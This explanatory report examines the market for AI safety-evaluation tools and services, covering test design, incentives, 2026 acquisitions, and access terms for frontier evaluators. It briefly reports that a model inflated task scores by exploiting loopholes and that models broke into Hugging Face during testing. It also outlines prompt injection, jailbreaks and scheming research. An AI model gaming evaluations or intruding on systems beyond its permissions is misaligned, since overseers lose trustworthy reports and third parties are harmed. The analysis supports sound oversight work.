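# Can a Commercial Market for AI Evaluation Tools Standardize Safety Testing?

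## What AI evaluation vendors sell, and what standardizing safety testing would mean

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to learn what they can do and how they fail. Safety testing is the part that looks for harmful behavior, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon or an office assistant deleting files nobody asked it to touch. Companies that build or use AI do much of this testing themselves. Outside businesses and nonprofits now also supply test software, hire out specialists who attack a system on request, or examine developers and publish their judgments.

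It is unclear whether competition will push AI evaluation vendors toward shared, rigorous methods or toward leniency with the companies that pay them. The answer depends a good deal on what the vendors sell and who is harmed when a test misses something.

### How a safety test works

The basic unit is the test item, which pairs an input for the system with criteria for success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, outlines one for a customer-support agent, a chatbot that can also take actions in a company's software. A frustrated customer wants a refund, and the agent should check who the customer is, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns of conversation. A second AI model often plays the customer.

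A harness is the software that feeds test items to a model, gives it tools and records its answers. It is easy to overlook, but it can change scores a lot, because a model that can retry a failed action may finish a task it would never complete in a simpler set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Raising the model's allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the largest allowance, so the tests did not reach the model's limit.

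The next step is scoring, which can be done by code, an AI model or human experts. A rule written in code, such as one that checks whether the refund appears in the shop's database, is cheap and gives the same verdict every time. But rules handle good answers that nobody foresaw badly, and they cannot judge tact. An AI model working from a written marking scheme can, but it is somewhat inconsistent, and its marks need checking against human ones. Human experts remain the reference, but they are slow and expensive.

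A test score shows whether a system is acceptable only once someone has set a pass mark. For each item, a tester may require every check to succeed or may accept a weighted total above some threshold. The test as a whole also needs a pass mark. A tester who sets the mark after seeing the score can choose one that the system passes. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the AI Security Institute's aim to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold.

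### Tools, testing services and attestations

An evaluation tool is software that runs tests on an AI system and scores the results. The usual buyer is a company that builds an AI product or is integrating one into its business. Its own engineers read the results, and it need not show them to anyone else. If the tool misses a fault, the company may have to handle complaints, issue refunds and make hurried repairs. Some of the harm may fall on customers instead, so the company's incentive to test rigorously is incomplete, and a team with a launch date may prefer less thorough testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety staff inside AI companies to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. Still, a company that buys a tool to find faults in its own product gains little if the tool doesn't find any.

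Testing services provide people as well as software. The best known is red teaming, testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. The AI Security Institute values it for the depth of experts' findings, but it takes so much labor that testers usually try each scenario only once. The company being tested generally pays, reads the findings first and decides what to fix, so its incentives are close to those of a tool buyer. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, likewise counts an outside consultant's work as the company checking itself when the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control.

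An attestation is a report or certificate that an evaluator issues for readers other than the party tested. An evaluator here is an outside organization that tests an AI system or checks a developer's safety claims. The demand for attestations comes from people who cannot inspect the system themselves. Most organizations buy their AI rather than build it, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a notice from techUK, the British technology trade association. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how such buyers choose, starts from the fact that users often cannot tell whether a system is reliable before they commit to it. Insurers, investors and regulators have much the same difficulty.

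The people who rely on an evaluation usually don't pay for it. In a developer-pays arrangement, the company being tested chooses and pays the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues report that the organizations assessing frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from those companies. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could fund evaluations instead, but there is little evidence yet on how well that works. A false pass, which is a favorable result for a system that does not meet the requirement, largely harms the outsiders who trusted it. ISO/IEC add that an attestation does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee.

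The same software can serve both purposes. A company might run a tool privately to find bugs, then send the same scores to a nervous client. Once the scores are for the client, the company no longer wants them to reveal problems.

An audit is a check of a developer's systems, records or conduct against stated criteria, ending in an attestation. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that a tester is competent and independent. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body approved by a government to assess AI developers or systems.

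### Five things that vendors could make common

"Standardizing" safety testing can mean standardizing reporting terms, test software, test content, pass marks, or the qualifications of testers. Vendors can agree on one of these and differ on the other four.

Reporting terms are the words and figures a tester uses to state a result. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt, given three tries at a task, will succeed on all three about 42% of the time. By the same arithmetic, it will succeed at least once about 98% of the time. A vendor could truthfully give 42%, 75% or 98% as its headline result, so a reader comparing two vendors' reports would need to know which measure each had chosen.

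A hypothetical example shows how vendors can share one layer but differ on others. An online shoe shop has an AI agent that may refund up to $100 once it has confirmed a customer's identity. Two vendors test the agent with the same free software.

| Layer | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting terms | Share of conversations that went correctly | Share of scenarios in which all three runs went correctly |
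| Test software | Free harness | The same free harness |
| Test content | 200 ordinary refund requests, one run each | 40 scenarios with an impostor asking for someone else's refund, three runs each |
| Pass mark | 90% of conversations correct | No refund to an impostor in any run |
| Qualifications | Software engineers, with no outside check on their skills | Security specialists with a professional certificate |

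Suppose the agent handles 96% of ordinary requests properly but falls for an impostor 5% of the time. Vendor A would see about 192 successes out of 200 and pass it. Vendor B would see about six wrongful refunds in 120 conversations and almost certainly fail it. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is 0.95 to the power of 120, or roughly 1 in 470. If vendor B kept its own scenarios but used vendor A's pass mark, the agent would pass, with about 114 of the 120 conversations (95%) handled correctly. The vendors reached different verdicts even though they shared the same software. Sharing the test content as well would not have been enough to make them agree, because the pass mark alone can change the verdict.

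Some layers of safety testing are harder to share than others. Software is the easiest, since anybody can adopt a free program. Test content is harder because a shoe shop and a hospital need different questions. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US government's standards institute, notes that requirements and methods vary considerably between applications. Public test items can also end up in a model's training data, so OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. Setting a pass mark requires judging how much harm is tolerable, which testing skill alone cannot settle.

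On qualifications, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares certifying individual testers, certifying their procedures, and accrediting their firms. It favors starting with individuals, on the ground that the market is too young for the other two. Agreement so far has been piecemeal. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI testing bodies, leaves out how to build a test, how to interpret the results, and red teaming.

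### Why a buyer cannot easily tell a good test from a bad one

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can judge by inspecting them, and wine, which a shopper can judge by drinking it. The buyer of a credence good may never learn its quality. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Car repair is the standard example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

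AI safety testing fits the description well. Suppose an agent leaks a customer's private data once in every 10,000 conversations. A careful tester who runs 500 independent conversations will see no leak about 95% of the time, and a careless tester who runs 20 will almost always see none, so both will probably deliver a clean report. Whether or not a leak happens the following year, the outcome proves little about the quality of the testing, since even the careful tester would probably have missed the problem.

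The score may also be wrong in ways that only close reading reveals. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of research skills. A researcher then found faulty items and a marking rule that rejected "96.12" for having too few decimal places. With the faults repaired and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Errors can also inflate results. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit evaluator METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, then cut the figure to about 6 after reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting loopholes. A customer who saw only the final number could not have detected either error.

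Safety against deliberate attack is even harder to check. In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) gives the example of a burglar alarm, whose owner can confirm that it beeps but not that it will stop burglars, who look for gaps the test missed. Grigg concludes that the seller of security is often as ignorant as the buyer. In the usual account of credence goods, by contrast, a seller, such as a mechanic, knows the truth and hides it. AI evaluators seem to fall between these two cases. They know how many hours they spent and which tests they skipped, but not how many faults remain.

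Attestations also differ from car repair in what the buyer wants. A cheated car owner is the customer and wants a proper repair, but a developer buying an attestation may be content with a superficial examination as long as it ends in a pass.

### Two expectations about competition

The hopeful view is that competition rewards accuracy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) expects transparency and third-party verification together to create a "race to the top" in safety practices. Brundage and colleagues describe how this would happen. Without credible audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. Audits reveal the difference, customers and governments favor the developers that pass, and other developers follow. Evaluators then have a reputation to protect, because a developer gains little from buying a certificate from a firm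 with a record of false passes. Tests could also converge because customers want results they can compare. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) suggests studying whether publishing reports regularly would strengthen this kind of pressure. This faith in markets predates the debate over AI evaluation. In *The demand for and supply of assurance*, Klein (2016) criticizes people who leave bread and cheese to free enterprise but turn to government for less tangible goods.

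The pessimistic view is that competition will make evaluators lenient. A developer can try several evaluators or tests and publish only the favorable result, a practice known as evaluation shopping. Strict evaluators would lose business and others would relax their standards to win customers, creating a race to the bottom. Brundage and colleagues also take this risk seriously, and warn of "rubber stamping" of the sort they see in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, described a related failure in computer security, where buyers accepted shallow figures such as the number of attack patterns a product recognized, and vendors who invested in quality tended to "die a quiet and lonely death". Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, find in a formal model that competition does not eliminate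 fraud.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the people who rely on a result can recognize a strict evaluator and insist on one. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe theoretical conditions under which prices alone remove the seller's incentive to cheat. One condition is that either the seller is liable for doing too little or the customer can verify which service the seller provided. AI evaluation could in principle meet either requirement through contracts, law or detailed reporting.

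A market can also converge on inaccurate tests. Grigg expects buyers and sellers who know too little to herd toward "best practices" that protect them from blame more than from attack. Such a market would be thoroughly standardized and still let dangerous systems through.

Several kinds of evidence bear on which expectation is right, and each has limits. Today's AI market shows who pays whom and what they publish, but not how many faults went unnoticed. Running different tests on the same models shows whether the tests agree, but tests that agree may share an error. Economic models identify the conditions under which leniency wins, but not how common those conditions are. Estimating the size of the effect requires experiments on inspectors and auditors in other trades, where researchers could compare testers under different payment rules. How well those results apply to AI depends on how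 closely it resembles those trades. The histories of older testing markets cover decades and show which layers became common and who pushed for them, but the many causes are hard to separate. The first AI audit laws show what governments are prepared to require, but they are too recent to have much of a record.

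## The AI evaluation market in 2025 and 2026: sellers, payers and takeovers

In 2026, larger companies, including OpenAI, agreed to buy at least five businesses that make AI evaluation tools. METR, Apollo Research and the other organizations that examine frontier models remain separate from the companies they test, but they depend on those companies for access to unreleased models, and some also take money from them.

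### What the tool companies sell

Promptfoo makes free, open-source software that engineers can use to attack their own chatbot or agent before release. It also makes a larger set of tools for big companies. The attacks include prompt injection (hiding instructions in a web page or document for the AI to obey), jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to ignore its rules), and attempts to make an agent leak data or misuse its tools. When OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy the company, it said more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo.

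Other tools monitor a system while customers are using it, which the industry calls observability. Arize's main product records each step an agent takes, which tools it calls and where it slows down or fails. It also scores the output, for example by measuring how often the system makes things up. According to Whiting (2026), in *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*, Arize builds its records on two published standards, OpenTelemetry and OpenInference. Other programs that follow these standards should be able to read the records. This standardization is modest because it covers how to log an agent's actions, such as paying a refund, but not how to judge whether the agent should have taken them.

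Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, reports that Haize Labs did red teaming for frontier developers and sold large companies a platform for evaluating and monitoring their AI. It also sold guardrails, filters that block unwanted inputs or outputs. Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI, which does similar work, to add security, governance and compliance features to a platform for building AI software, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

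The Munich start-up trail ML mainly sells compliance software. The software works out which rules apply to an AI system and checks whether a customer's controls satisfy them. These rules include the EU's AI Act and ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (Stan, 2026) notes that the checks run again whenever the underlying evidence changes, whereas a conventional assessment might happen once a year. The software can also block an AI agent from taking an action that would break the customer's policy.

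Compliance tools fall between finding one's own faults and convincing others. A company runs one privately, but partly to produce a record it can show a regulator or client. Stan argues that such products sell because the legal duty is heavy and there is little checking. The European unit that enforces the AI Act's rules on frontier models has 36 people. A customer who doubts that anyone will look closely has less reason to pay for a demanding test. OpenAI's advertised plans for Promptfoo also include reports that help companies meet compliance expectations.

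### The takeovers of 2026

| Announced or reported | Company bought | Buyer | Price | Stated plan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Promptfoo | OpenAI, a frontier developer | — | Build the tests into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents; continue the open-source project | OpenAI |
| August 5 | Enkrypt AI | Anaconda, a platform for building AI software | — | Add security, governance and compliance features to the platform | SecurityInfoWatch |
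| August 13 | Arize | Dynatrace, which sells software monitoring | $915 million | Combine AI evaluation with Dynatrace's monitoring; Arize's chief executive keeps leading the team | Whiting |
| September 17 | Haize Labs | Beacon, a holding company for software firms | Undisclosed | Turn the team into a research group serving Beacon's 45 companies | Dina |
| October 5 | trail ML | Collibra, which sells data and AI governance software | Undisclosed | Automate AI governance for Collibra's customers | Stan |

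All five buyers want the tool, or the people who made it, as part of something larger, and none is an independent testing firm. A company that already uses Dynatrace to monitor its websites may accept the AI tests that come with it without comparing them to others. Such bundling could make tests common among one platform's users but leave them inconsistent across platforms. But a market with a few big vendors has fewer parties that need to agree, and chip-design software also consolidated.

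The Haize Labs deal is different because it moves skilled testers to other work. Haize's staff used to test frontier models, and they will now work on software for clients that Beacon says range "from campgrounds to construction companies". That work may do more good, but the deal leaves frontier developers with one less outside firm to hire. A takeover can have this effect even if the buyer has no interest in weakening tests.

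Sales and takeover prices do not measure how rigorous a tool is. The $915 million price for Arize, about $815 million of it in cash, reflects what Dynatrace hopes to earn in a market that it projects will exceed $10 billion by 2030. OpenAI's announcement of the Promptfoo deal includes a customer figure but not the share of faults the tool detects. A quarter of the Fortune 500 could use a tool because it finds many faults, or because it is free and quick to install. To find out which, someone would have to plant known faults in a set of AI systems and count how many each tool caught.

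Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations omit how often a model writes insecure code and how much its answers vary. Booz Allen evaluates AI for clients, so it gains if buyers come to distrust the usual tests. Still, readers can easily check the complaint about variation by seeing whether a report includes repeated runs.

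### When a model developer owns the test

OpenAI owns Promptfoo, which engineers use to test applications built with many companies' models. OpenAI therefore controls a tool that people use to evaluate its competitors' models.

The owner could gain an advantage without falsifying results. Suppose Promptfoo adds 100 new attacks in June that OpenAI's researchers saw in April. The researchers could train OpenAI's next model to resist those attacks. In customers' tests, that model might fail on 5 of the 100 and a rival's model on 30, even if the two are equally weak against attacks that neither company has seen. Default settings also matter, because many users won't change them. For instance, if an AI model does the scoring, somebody has to choose which company's model to use.

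Test results are also commercially useful. When a customer runs hundreds of attacks on a model from one of OpenAI's rivals, the results show that model's weak points, and anyone who stores them can study them. OpenAI has announced no plan to exploit Promptfoo in either of these ways. A tool caught favoring its owner would probably lose people's trust quickly, but early access to attacks would leave little evidence for outsiders to find.

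Promptfoo's open-source license addresses some of these concerns. Anyone can read the public code and compare versions from before and after the takeover, so a scoring rule that favored OpenAI's models would be hard to hide. Anyone can also start a separate copy (a fork) if OpenAI takes the project in a bad direction. But the license does not prevent OpenAI's model builders from seeing new attacks early, and it does not cover features that exist only inside Frontier.

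OpenAI has promised to keep building the open-source project alongside the paid features. It set no minimum period for the promise and named no outside body to oversee the project. A fork would give users some protection if OpenAI lost interest, but its volunteers would be competing with a funded team and would have to keep writing new attacks as models became resistant to the old ones.

The stakes are fairly low for an engineer looking for bugs, who can run a second tool and compare the results. They are higher for a client who accepts a Promptfoo report as proof that an agent is safe. If the agent runs on Frontier, OpenAI may have supplied the model, the platform and the test.

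### Money and access for frontier evaluators

Few organizations evaluate frontier models. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies behavior such as deception and manipulation. Others specialize in fields such as hacking or biology.

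Outside testers have few developers to work with, and each developer usually decides who can test its models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a security company called Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints (copies of the model saved before it was finished) and the versions it was considering for launch.

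According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers every outside assessor compensation, either as a fee or as free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct reason to be lenient, but an evaluator who expects to be hired again for the next model may still hesitate to delay a launch.

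METR told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier developers, but it still depends on them for access to private models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that developers give evaluators this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator that refuses all payment can still lose access to the models it evaluates. Economic accounts of developer-pays testing usually concentrate on fees, but early access can give developers much the same influence over frontier evaluators.

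Evaluators have had good access in some cases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The developers also described how they used and monitored AI internally. In July, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and compared it with pre-release checkpoints.

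Some evaluators also have products to sell. Apollo invites visitors to its website to try a product called Watcher, and Transluce makes Docent, a program for analyzing what AI agents do. Income from these products could make an evaluator less dependent on testing contracts, but it could also create a new conflict of interest if the buyers were the developers it assesses.

### Too little time and computing power

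Several evaluators complained to Axios in July 2026 that developers were giving them less time to test models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. They said they often also had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and reached its usage cap before they could finish a large test. Axios did not say how many testers complained and did not name most of them, so the complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

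The AI Security Institute's hacking tests suggest that a shortage of time or computing power makes a false pass more likely. An evaluator who reaches a usage cap early has seen less of what a model can do. Readers can allow for the cap if the evaluator reports it, but otherwise they can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or just reached the cap.

New tests are also expensive to build. Amin Karbasi of the networking equipment company Cisco told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a familiar test, developers may be training on it. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking test, based on serious, unpublished flaws in real software. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the responsible way to build it would be to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments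 also bid. At those prices, the information for a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier developer dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

Chan attributed the short deadlines and limited connections to the voluntary arrangement. An evaluator with no right to test a model has little leverage when it asks for more time.

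### The right to publish

A developer has no need to find a lenient evaluator if it can stop a strict one from publishing its findings. In 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. One extract requires an assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research, and treats anything the assessor discovers by using an unreleased model as confidential. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so an assessor working under it could not freely tell readers what restrictions applied.

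Other extracts are less restrictive. One exempts noncommercial research on models that OpenAI has already released, and its confidentiality duties generally end after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says that it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after such a review. But outsiders cannot count the reports that evaluators never submitted or that OpenAI declined to approve, and they can infer little about those reports from the tone of the published ones.

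For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each developer, the developers approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. This compromise gave readers information about several companies' internal models that they would otherwise not have had, but it let each company withhold facts about itself.

### The dispute over METR's personal ties

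Critics of the existing evaluators have focused more on personal connections than on money. Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives thought the main safety groups were too close to the leading companies. People at METR in particular drew criticism for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk.

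The criticism followed METR's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during safety testing. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who had since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials said the field has always been small, and that people from the companies that build frontier models are well suited to testing them.

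METR's reply deals reasonably well with the investigation itself but less well with future work, because METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI again and the family connection to the foundation's board now exists. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Disclosure and waiting periods can reduce the risk, and OpenAI includes both in the protocols for its newest agreements. However, a long waiting period would keep some of the people who know the systems best from testing them.

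### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would work inside the company for a time. The table draws on what OpenAI and the evaluators have published. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes part of this material at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms announced |
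|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing or use inside OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, in order to monitor and correct training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
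| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |

Goodfire's role is closest to consulting. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought it looked like contract work. He also relayed a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. Any evaluator that might later sell itself to a developer has a reason to please that developer now, regardless of who pays for the current test.

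Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. The team can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

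Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its findings on the internal model will go to the committee but not to the public. This is a serious gap. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has argued that a badly behaved model can now do damage before release, during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face incident is an example.

Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work an essential part of the deal. Readers will therefore be able to see that OpenAI had some evidence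 removed and how much Apollo thinks it matters, but not the evidence itself. This is better than the 2025 extract, under which even the terms were secret.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so employees with bad news may well keep it to themselves.

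OpenAI told NPR in reply that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had invited credible groups when nobody was forcing it to, but he said the arrangement did not keep Altman's promise.

The episode offers some support for the hope that competition improves safety practices. Anthropic was the first to pledge employee-level access for independent evaluators, and Altman then pledged the same, although providing the access proved harder than pledging it. There were also other pressures. The Hugging Face incident had alarmed the public, and OpenAI links its program to commitments under a White House accord.

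OpenAI's program has not yet produced common methods. The four evaluators work under different terms and mostly ask different questions, so readers cannot tell from their reports whether one was stricter than another unless at least two test the same claim with the same access. The shared expectations so far come largely from the company being tested. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often allow this too, to avoid giving criminals a working attack. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers could at least compare how much freedom each one had.

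### How much demand there is for outside checks

Assurance is the trade's term for measuring AI systems and telling others how far to trust them. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, studied why so few organizations buy it from outsiders. The main finding of its March 2026 report, *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, is that demand comes from regulation, legal liability or market expectations. The report also predicts that demand will grow as the quality of assurance improves, but that would require buyers to recognize quality, which they generally can't. The Partnership also wrote a companion report on how to make assurers trustworthy.

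Insurers have a reason to buy AI evaluations because they lose money when an insured system fails. The Partnership thinks they will help the market eventually, but not soon. Insurance and assurance lack many of the same things they need to develop, so neither can simply make the other grow. Insurance also mainly covers legal liability, which leaves out harms that nobody can sue over.

These conclusions came from consultation. Partnership on AI's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* (2026) describes extensive discussions with interested parties and guidance from a working group. According to Wahl's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (2026), a 2025 workshop also informed the report on demand. Wahl works for Armilla, an AI insurance company that sent someone to the workshop. Participants like these know the market well, and many would profit if it grew. Their views are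 good evidence about obstacles but not about how many companies buy assurance or how much they spend.

The Partnership also polled attendees at a workshop it ran with Britain's National Physical Laboratory at an AI standards summit in Glasgow. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that 46% of the 76 respondents chose legislation as a promising way to raise demand, and 41% chose greater transparency through incident reports and public registers of AI uses. Fewer chose insurance or a legal safe harbor, which would protect companies whose systems had passed an assessment. Among attendees, 52% named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. These percentages describe opinion among specialists rather than AI buyers in general.

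According to Pratt, demand for assurance is low because companies lack clear legal expectations, know little about what assurers offer or what risks newer systems carry, and worry about exposing proprietary technology. Assurers also reported that clients requested monitoring after release less than any other service. Yet Dynatrace agreed to pay $915 million for a company whose software does this kind of monitoring. This is probably because a company that buys monitoring software keeps the results and decides who sees them, whereas an outside assurer needs access to the company and may record something unwelcome. If so, growing sales of evaluation tools do not show that companies want independent scrutiny.

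Some buyers have good reasons to want rigor. In British defence and security, government bodies buy AI and suffer the consequences if it fails. An Imperial College London study found that they want assurance because errors could be very damaging and because they need to check what AI suppliers tell them. They turn to outside assurers because they lack skilled staff and want independent tests. But confusion about what assurers were offering limited demand, as did slow purchasing, a shortage of money and barriers to sharing information. Changing who pays therefore solves only part of the problem, since a motivated buyer still has to work out which test is worth having.

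The best interview evidence on quality comes from *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by a British research body, the Ada Lovelace Institute, and an American nonprofit, the Center for Democracy and Technology. It draws on interviews with 15 professionals and experts. Some did audits or tested models, and others worked on technical standards or on training and certifying testers. The interviews can show what people in the field disagree about, but 15 is too few to show how common each view is.

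The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should check claims about a system's performance and risks, and that the people doing it need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge. They disagreed about how to apply that knowledge and how much of each kind was necessary. Many wanted standards to make the work more consistent, but some found that standards in practice narrowed what they could examine. An auditor with a fixed checklist may be unable to pursue a problem it omits.

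Groves and colleagues also define independence more strictly than market participants do. They count an assessor as a third party only if it has no contract with the organization it assesses, and otherwise as a second party. By that definition, all four of OpenAI's embedded evaluators are second parties, including Transluce, which takes no fee. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is often unclear in practice.

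The interviewees supported certification in general, but they also disagreed about who should certify, and some feared that a certificate would do too little to standardize or improve practices. The UK government's plan to begin by certifying individual testers would have to overcome both problems. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* highlights a related finding, that assurers have no universally accepted standards to test against and no consensus on who should write them. Whoever writes the standards influences what counts as assurance, so companies and professions with different interests all have reason to want to write them.

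## Whether AI safety tests agree, and the shared methods written so far

Because assurers have no accepted standards to test against, they choose their own tests. Researchers who ran several tests on the same AI models found that this choice matters a lot. A model can look safer than a rival in one test and more dangerous in another. Changing the harness or how answers are marked can also reverse the models' ranking.

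Two tests can disagree and both be right if they measure different things. An eye test and a hearing test, for example, would rank the same people differently.

### Different tests on the same models

In the largest comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 53 models up to 1,000 items from each of 56 public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. They grouped the benchmarks by what each claims to measure, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning mostly did, but those of bias, refusal and recognition of unsafe content often did not. For some pairs, the models that did well on one benchmark tended to do worse on the other.

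In Desai and colleagues' statistical model, a shared scoring format had about twice the weight of a shared subject in predicting whether benchmarks agreed. When they sorted scoring formats into only two groups, scored by an AI model or not, a shared subject no longer predicted agreement. They caution that agreement may be weak because safety depends on the task and the user, rather than because the benchmarks are badly built. Even so, a buyer who reads that a model "passed a bias test" learns little without knowing which test.

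Tests of AI agents also rank models differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) ran 18 models through three agent benchmarks and found a median correlation between benchmarks of only 0.22, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The study also shows that a small sample can mislead. With seven models, higher scores on one measure seemed to go with lower scores on another, with a correlation of −0.64, but with all 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

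*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports even less agreement, but one of its four columns of results looks doubtful. The study tested 12 models on obeying harmful requests, on breaking rules to hit a target, and on two benchmarks of prompt injection, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Overall agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But every AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while no InjecAgent attack did. Li and colleagues attribute this to capable agents following every instruction they meet, and note that the pattern holds across AgentDojo's different office settings.

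A simpler explanation is that the column is reversed. Li and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. If that score already counts successful attacks, the subtraction would make the most resistant models look the most vulnerable in every office setting. Reversing the column and recalculating from the published rates raises overall agreement to about 0.45, which is moderate. Until someone checks the raw data, the 0.10 figure is weak evidence that agent tests contradict each other.

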